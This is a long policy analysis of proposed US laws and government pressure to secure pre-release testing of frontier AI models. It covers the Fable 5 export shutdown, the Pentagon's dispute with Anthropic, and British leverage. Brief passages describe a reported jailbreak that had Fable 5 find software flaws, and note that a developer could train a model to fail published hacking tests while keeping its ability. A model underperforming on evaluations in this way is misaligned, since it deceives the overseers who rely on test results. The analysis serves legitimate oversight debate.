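In early December 2026, the US Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest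 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Release depends on approval | Yes |
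| Can the government block release? | Yes, if it finds a model dangerous | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, by decision of the commerce secretary |
| When duties start | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

The bills differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep a model unreleased until the government approved it, while the FRONTIER Act would let a release go ahead unless the government stepped in. Sexton criticised the July version for not requiring anyone to decide, before each launch, whether the model was safe to release. It did require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

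The SAFE AI Act would require earlier testing than the others, since its evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally as well as before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Its main weakness is that most of its duties would start 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by late 2026, so a generation of models could be released before those duties began.

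Independent verification organisations are private auditors that the government would license and developers would pay. Sexton thinks they could work at the industry's pace and be harder for the White House to pressure, but could also approve models without proper scrutiny because the developers pay them. They would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information, which matters most for tests involving weapons.

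In an earlier Senate bill, introduced in 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed instead that the Department of Energy run the evaluations. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

### Minimal compliance

Opponents say that developers under a legal duty will do only what the law requires. Suppose four developers voluntarily give testers 20 days with each new model, and a fifth gives none. If Congress then requires ten days from everyone and the four cut back to that minimum, total testing time falls from 80 days to 50, but testers examine all five models instead of four.

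Whether this is an improvement depends on what testers find in the second ten days and how dangerous the fifth developer's model is. Supporters of a law care most about the fifth developer, because one badly protected model can do great harm however careful the other four developers are. They can also write a better minimum, as the EU code does by tying testing time to the risk and the method. Ten days would not satisfy the code where a test needed thirty.

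A weak law can displace stronger ones, which is a bigger danger than a low minimum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked draft from Anthropic was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, though Congress could remove that protection from a bill before passing it.

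### Delay in the courts

A developer that objects to a testing order can sue, and a few weeks of argument could use up the whole test window. It could cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a business must generally have a chance to contest an inspection demand before the government punishes it for refusing. Disclosure laws risk violating the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content policies probably did so.

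A law stays in force during a legal challenge unless a court suspends it. A developer that challenged a testing requirement before the EU's Court of Justice would therefore normally have to hand over its model while the case was pending. An American developer would have to persuade a judge to block the order in the meantime.

The design of the law also determines who benefits from delay. A developer that fights over access delays its own launch if the model can't go on sale without approval, but benefits from each week in court if the government has to act to stop the release. This is an argument for the MONITOR Act's approach, although a licensing system would itself probably attract a more determined legal challenge.

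Clear authority from Congress would also help a testing rule survive a legal challenge. In 2002, a federal court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's rule requiring paediatric drug testing because the agency lacked the power to make it. Congress restored the requirement by statute a year later.

### Too few skilled staff

The staffing objection has the most evidence behind it. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, higher than the Associated Press's figure of $10 million, and still considers it too small for systematic testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for mandatory assessments, warned that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". New bills do not automatically fix this. One critique of the July bill was titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing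 office*.

The obvious response is to give CAISI more money. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, have called for at least $100 million a year, which would be seven to ten times CAISI's current budget. The original draft of the Great American AI Act proposed the same minimum.

The number of models may also be manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each developer released four covered models a year, CAISI would test 20 a year, slightly fewer than the two or so a month it seems to have averaged so far. But a test that could block a release would need far more care than many of those evaluations did, and the SAFE AI Act would require staff inside every company year-round.

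A science of testing doesn't exist yet, and money can't supply it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of mandatory verification, concedes that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. It therefore prefers private verifiers, who would have to develop the tests quickly and keep rebuilding them. Sexton proposes making any decision to block a model temporary and reversible where possible, because a finding of safety is a judgement that later evidence may overturn.

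The uncertainty is a much bigger problem for a law that licenses models than for one that requires developers to give testers access. A licensing regulator would have to draw a line between safe and unsafe models and defend it in court. To require access, Congress only has to specify which models the law covers, how long testers get, and which versions developers must supply. AISI and CAISI already know how to use that access.

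## The case against testing by informal government pressure

Some critics worry that American developers can't refuse to take part in testing, even though every agreement is voluntary on paper. They argue that officials can now delay a company's product without publishing a rule, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Most of them want Congress to pass a law that binds officials as well as companies.

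### The due-process objection

Due process means, roughly, that people subject to official power can learn the rules in advance, hear the reasons for a decision and challenge it. In July 2026 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute compared the White House's approach with drug licensing by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Londoño opposes licensing AI models this way, but noted that the FDA must decide on technical grounds and that Congress oversees it. Londoño called the White House process "a licensing system in disguise" and found almost none of these safeguards in it.

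Adam Conner makes a similar case from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the licensing system is the combined effect of several steps, starting with the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. Almost two weeks after that, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

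The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Officials can truthfully say they only made a request, but they made it just after forcing a rival's models off the market. The request was enough to change the launch, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

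Londoño expects companies that refuse testing to face retaliation. The action against Anthropic is weak evidence for that, because Londoño reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured it was safe. The action is better evidence that the process is unpredictable, since a developer may cooperate and still lose its product without having seen any rule that it broke.

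Some people close to the administration had the same worry before Trump signed the June order. The White House called off an earlier signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's concern that voluntary review could become licensing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says this happened in China, where regulators turned a light registration requirement into a veto over AI products. American companies have a much better chance of defeating their government in court than Chinese companies, so the comparison shows how a system can change but not how likely that is in the United States.

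Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Londoño wants a narrower law, limited to significant risks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that would bind the next administration too.

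A law would not by itself keep politics out of testing. Londoño notes that even the FDA could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. A company can fight such an order more easily when a statute defines what the agency may do, but it still loses sales during the dispute.

### The unpublished framework

The dispute over secrecy centres on the framework that officials finished in August under Trump's June order. They classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House still planned to show the framework only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order does not require the White House to publish it.

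According to an article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the companies that would see the details include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Axios expected the framework to set rules for the government's early access to models, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

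Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the joint letter. The other signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The signatories accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions. But they said the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was trying to write its own rules.

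The signatories also said that secrecy favours the largest developers. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies had generally been left out of the administration's talks. Google can plan its launches around the rules, but a start-up whose next model might cross the threshold can't because it hasn't read them. Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

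How much this hurts open-source developers depends on whether the framework covers them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy describes it as a review of models whose code is not public, which would exclude open-source developers. But Axios's sources said officials and companies discussed open-source models at a meeting on the framework, and developers who weren't there have no way to find out what was decided.

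Protect Democracy sought the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and, on 1 September, sued four federal bodies, including the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It wanted information on the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later it received 132 pages. Officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

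The two sides reached an agreement later in September. In early November, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials how far the industry had influenced the framework. They had reason to ask, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and Altman visited the White House to discuss details of the tests shortly before officials announced that they were final, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and these companies know the most about their own models, but an American agency writing a binding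 rule normally also has to publish a draft and take comments from the public. The White House avoided that step by using a voluntary framework.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI used to publish reports on the models it tested. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.)

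The pause was partial at first. In July NIST posted a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But in August Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate under Trump's AI Action Plan. By November the pause was complete. The Commerce Department also took down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

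Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also objected. In a letter to two White House officials, he praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that the published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

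The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the AP that CAISI's findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

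There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but the arrangement is still a problem because it is informal. If the commerce secretary orders CAISI to drop a test, the order passes through a known chain of command and Congress can ask about it, whereas a phone call from a White House aide making the same request may leave no record. CAISI staff also have reason to be nervous, because CAISI lost two directors between April and July. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed Burns's firing on the administration's hostility to that company.

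The Department of Homeland Security shares responsibility for the classified tests under the June order through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA is therefore in a poor position to challenge the NSA's judgement.

### How secrecy affects the tests

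A developer can prepare better for a test when it knows what the testers are looking for. The threshold only determines which models the framework covers, and no published rule specifies what result would lead officials to request a delay. Officials might worry about a model's ability to find unknown software flaws, or about how easily users can get past its safeguards. A developer that guesses wrong may spend its last weeks before launch on the wrong problem, or restrict the model so heavily that ordinary customers lose useful features.

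The public currently gets neither the test scores nor the methods, and outsiders can't judge a score without knowing how testers got it. Suppose the NSA found that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. That would be reassuring if testers had given the model expert tools and a hundred attempts at each task, but worrying if they had given it basic tools and one attempt.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compares testing AI models with auditing banks, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Londoño asks whether people harmed by a model can still hold its developer liable if the developer made a false safety claim and the government let the model through anyway. A court could answer that more easily if it knew what the government had checked.

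AISI still publishes some of its results, which could partly make up for American secrecy. But in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If only the US government tests a model and it publishes no results, the public has to rely on the developer's own account.

The last concern is that officials could use tests to reward or punish companies. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Conner describes hypothetical cases in which the White House names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. Secrecy would make such abuses hard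 to detect, and it also makes honest tests less credible. The administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026. If CAISI now found a real danger in one of Anthropic's models, many people would suspect a political motive, and CAISI would have no published method with which to defend its finding.

### What officials could publish safely

There is a good case for keeping some details of the testing secret. A realistic hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, so publishing it would show attackers flaws they could exploit. A developer could also train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. It might want to do this because a model that scores below the threshold falls outside the framework.

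These arguments apply to the test tasks much more than to the rest of the framework:

| Part of the system | Risk in publishing it | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | High, since attackers and developers could both exploit them | The types of skill involved, and old tasks once the flaws are fixed |
| Exact threshold | Moderate, since a developer could aim just below it | A description in words of the hacking ability that concerns officials |
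| Security rules for storing models | Moderate, since spies could look for gaps | The general standard that agencies must meet |
| Choice of trusted partners | Low | The criteria and how to apply |
| Review procedure | Very low | Deadlines, who decides, and when officials may request a delay |
| Results | Depends on the detail | After release, the main findings, the length of access and the amount of elicitation |

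The institutes have already published results on hacking without revealing their tests. In the July assessment of Kimi K3, they reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A criminal might use that result to choose a model, but anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3 and found out by trying. For a model that only its developer can run, AISI could wait to publish the result until the developer has fixed the weakness.

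A developer could contest a decision only if officials had to explain why they want a delay and someone outside the White House could overrule them. Publishing the procedure would not ensure either. Neither step requires officials to publish secrets. They could give classified reasons to the developer's employees who hold security clearances, and a judge could review those reasons in private, as American judges already do in some national security cases.

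## What leverage governments have over developers

The American government's strongest powers over developers have nothing to do with testing agreements. In 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic, which had not refused a test in either case. The Commerce Department's export controls took the company's best models offline for more than two weeks, and the Pentagon barred Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its systems. Supporters of a testing law are therefore partly right that a developer can refuse a test without penalty, and critics of informal pressure are partly right that refusing is already dangerous.

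A government can also reward cooperation with contracts, customers, classified information or expert help. The usefulness of these rewards for testing depends on whether officials can offer them in return for something specific, such as three weeks of access to a new model, and whether the developer would believe the offer.

### Export controls and the shutdown of June 2026

Under American export law, a company that gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States has made an export (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule. According to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), the June action was a letter of this kind under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the first use of that act against a commercial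 AI model. The act exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company that receives such a letter has few quick ways to challenge it.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the version for general use and, according to Anthropic, had the stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone, and it did so that night. Its other models stayed available.

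The letter cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

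That is the account of a company defending its main product, and officials may have seen more in the jailbreak than Anthropic did. They restored access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launched | Launched |
| 12 June | Offline for all users | Offline for all users |
| 26 June | Still offline | Government allows access for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
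| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Still limited, with talks on adding international partners |

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter dated 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. In return, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters and also described further cooperation with the government on an AI protocol. Anthropic also added new safeguards. It said that CAISI researchers had tested both the new and the old safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", The Free Press Journal reported.

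A government test probably helped to end the shutdown, though earlier government tests had not prevented it. In the weeks before the launch, American officials, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours, by Anthropic's count, attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had done what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system, but the model was still shut down three days after launch.

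Lutnick's action shows that the government's leverage doesn't depend on any testing agreement. He didn't need Anthropic's consent, a bad test result or a broken promise. RUSI concludes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Other developers could draw the same conclusion. Two weeks after the action, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Export controls have limits as a way of getting models tested. The law governs who may receive a technology and doesn't directly entitle CAISI to a copy of an unreleased model, although officials can ask for one in return for a licence, much as they obtained promises in June. Controls also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

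Cutting off access to models also hurts America's allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI expects such cut-offs to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. An administration that wants the world to use American AI therefore can't cut off access often.

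A second such directive might also harm the developer less than the first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A company that could do this reliably would lose only its foreign customers under a similar order.

### Government contracts and the Pentagon dispute

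A government that buys AI models can set conditions on its purchases without a new law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the most forceful use of this power so far, but it was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies were already running security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for the Pentagon's systems.

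That detail comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

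On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress intended for saboteurs and hostile suppliers. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

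Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one applies only to the Pentagon and the other applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the second go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

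The contract, worth at most $100 million a year on average, was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

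The two courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and that the narrower law applied to adversaries who might sabotage a system, which Anthropic was not. The evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei "we are very close here".

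The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The broader law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic cannot turn off a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon has to keep upgrading. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because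 Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

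For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can't enforce the wider boycott that Hegseth announced.

By late 2026, the Pentagon's campaign had failed to get Anthropic to accept the clause, while the export controls had produced commitments from the company in 18 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up a principle it had publicly defended, whereas Lutnick's demands were closer to what it was already doing. A developer that skips a test to save time would probably give in sooner than one that believes it is preventing mass surveillance.

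The government also weakened its threat against Anthropic by continuing to seek the company's newest model, Mythos. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model, and Chatham House cites reports that the company's engineers were helping the National Security Agency to use it.

Competition between developers, however, gives the government more leverage. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, so any developer that wants this business now has to give up such limits.

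A much simpler version of this power would suit testing better. An agency could state in its contracts that it buys models only from developers that give CAISI a set number of days with each new frontier model before release. This wouldn't require anyone to call the company a threat. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon on almost everything else, but accepted that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". California already has a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, and the law firm Ropes & Gray expects such standards to influence the wider market.

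Such a clause would have to cover every frontier model that the company releases, including those the government has no plans to use. The Pentagon's existing tests cover the models it buys, and Anthropic sells it versions called Claude Gov that have fewer restrictions. Testing Claude Gov reveals little about the safeguards on the public model. The clause would also give the government no leverage over a developer that sells little to it.

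### Early access to government customers

The trusted-partner scheme in Trump's June order rewards developers, and agencies could link that reward more directly to testing. The order also directs CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models. A developer in the framework can therefore meet future customers before its competitors do.

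RUSI argues that early-access status could become a "procurement advantage" and make it harder for competitors to catch up. According to Ropes & Gray, if most developers join a voluntary scheme, joining can become the accepted standard of care, and a company that declined may have to explain why to customers or in court after something goes wrong.

Officials could easily withhold this reward over one missed test by leaving the developer out of the next round of partnerships. But a small hospital's business is worth little to a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the reward is mostly the government's endorsement and the larger contracts that may follow. Withholding it would also hurt the government, since a hospital that can't get the best model for finding flaws in its network is easier to attack. Because the White House has kept the framework secret, a developer can't check whether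 officials are enforcing a testing rule or acting on a grudge.

The order could also deter foreign developers. Ropes & Gray notes that a company outside the United States might get into trouble at home for giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

### Classified knowledge and expertise

Developers can buy a lot of testing skill, and Anthropic used private organisations as well as two governments to attack Fable 5. But governments have classified knowledge that developers can't buy, about how foreign intelligence services break into networks and which biological methods most worry weapons experts. A government tester can use that knowledge to design a test and then tell the developer what to fix, even if the tester can't explain every reason.

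The June order adds a clearinghouse where the government and companies would coordinate finding, confirming and fixing software flaws. Ropes & Gray thinks the information could be valuable to those who join, but warns that a court might later order a company to hand over what it had shared.

CAISI's expertise gives developers a good reason to return to testing, but withholding it is a weak threat. Suppose CAISI knows of a way around a model's biological safeguards and the developer has just skipped a test. CAISI could keep quiet as punishment, but this would leave the public using a model with an unfixed vulnerability. The developer knows that a responsible tester would warn it anyway.

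Officials sometimes hold back what they know for other reasons. On 12 June Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that led to the shutdown. If the government had shared a full technical report a week earlier, the company might have fixed the problem and avoided the shutdown.

### Publicity

The easiest response to a skipped test is to announce it. An institute could publish a page for each frontier model listing the date the institute received access, the type of access and the release date, or the words "not submitted". This is proportionate and needs no new law, and officials can do it the same day.

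The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence that business customers take notice when a government criticises an AI company, but it is an extreme case. The hundred or so worried customers were reacting to a president's public attack and a threatened boycott, and a line in a table would worry them much less. Government lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the attack. Lin attributed the rise to the protection of the court's order, but it could equally mean that the attack did not worry investors.

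Publicity works best when most developers take part, because readers notice when one of five is missing. If three are missing, readers may decide that the test is unimportant.

It also carries a risk for the institute, which needs the same company's permission to test its next model. An embarrassed developer might return quickly to repair its reputation, or it might refuse to cooperate again. Publishing the same facts about every model would reduce that risk, because nobody would have to choose which companies to embarrass. Judge Lin's ruling would not prevent the publication of a plain record of who submitted what, because the officials in that case were punishing a company for its opinions.

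The United States has largely given this power up, since CAISI no longer publishes its research. Britain still has it.

### The threat of legislation

A developer has reason to cooperate if it thinks refusing will lead to a law it would like less. In the United States, that threat is weak at the federal level. Several bills are before Congress, but President Trump opposes new rules and in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws on AI. One skipped test is unlikely to change many votes, though a serious accident involving an untested model could. The threat therefore depends more on how dangerous the model turns out to be than on whether the developer submitted it for testing.

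The threat of legislation also has less force against a company that says it wants a law. In its statement on the June shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Such a company might still worry about the details of a bill, or about Congress writing one in a panic.

The government could use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, more directly to support testing. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 shows that the administration still thinks it can use the act against AI companies. A president could restore the reporting requirement without asking Congress. Officials would then receive developers' own results, which are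 useful but don't replace outside tests. A company might challenge the order on the grounds that it stretches a national defence law to cover peacetime use.

### What Britain can offer and withhold

Britain has much less leverage. Most frontier developers are American and earn most of their money outside Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government can also restrict exports of sensitive technology, but this gives it little leverage over models that are imported.

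AISI's strength is that developers value its work. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and a longer public record of testing. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 on the night of the shutdown, it named AISI among those who had tested the safeguards. Anthropic was in trouble with its own government and evidently thought that AISI's name would help. AISI also has ties to British intelligence, which give it access to some of the secret knowledge that private testers lack. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board of AISI's forerunner in 2023.

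Research funding gives AISI less leverage. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The money is mainly for outside researchers, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the fund's backers, so AISI would gain nothing by threatening to withdraw the grants.

The British government could refuse future contracts to developers that don't give AISI pre-release access to their models. It signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services. But the contracts would probably be small for companies of this size, and a department that had built a service around Claude or ChatGPT would suffer if it had to switch. Britain would need new legislation to bar an untested model from the market, and after more than two years of promised bills, developers have little reason to expect that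 soon.

The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks, including the right to demand access to a model. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to let the EU's AI Office test their models because it is a regulator. Britain's AISI has probably had better access partly because it can't penalize them.

The US government can also overrule any agreement between AISI and a developer. The June letter barred access for all foreign nationals, and its wording covered AISI's British staff as well as ordinary users. In September the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release. Because the US government controls developers' export licences, its requests carry more weight than any skill or funding Britain can offer. A group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a British frontier model, which might eventually make Britain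 less dependent on American models but wouldn't give AISI access to those models.

### Which powers fit a single skipped test

A threat works only if the developer believes the government would carry it out. Suppose an American company releases a model after giving CAISI two days to test it instead of the three weeks CAISI had requested. The Commerce Department could cut off the model's foreign users, but that would disrupt allied governments and American exports over a missed test. The Pentagon could try another supply-chain designation, but could then spend months defending it in court. Even under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law, officials would have to explain how a consumer model that CAISI didn't test threatens the Pentagon's own systems.

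Officials would be much more likely to use these powers if they thought the model itself was dangerous. The June shutdown shows that they may act quickly and on evidence that the developer considers weak. That gives a cautious company a reason to keep officials informed, but little reason to care about the length of a test, because cooperating didn't protect Anthropic.

Governments can easily target testing with contract conditions, early access to customers and a public record of missed tests, and could use any of these over a single model. But they may not be strong enough. If waiting three weeks would cost a developer $300 million in sales to a rival, it won't wait to protect a $100 million government contract, and bad publicity may not make up the difference. In Britain, where the contracts are smaller, most of the pressure would have to come from bad publicity.

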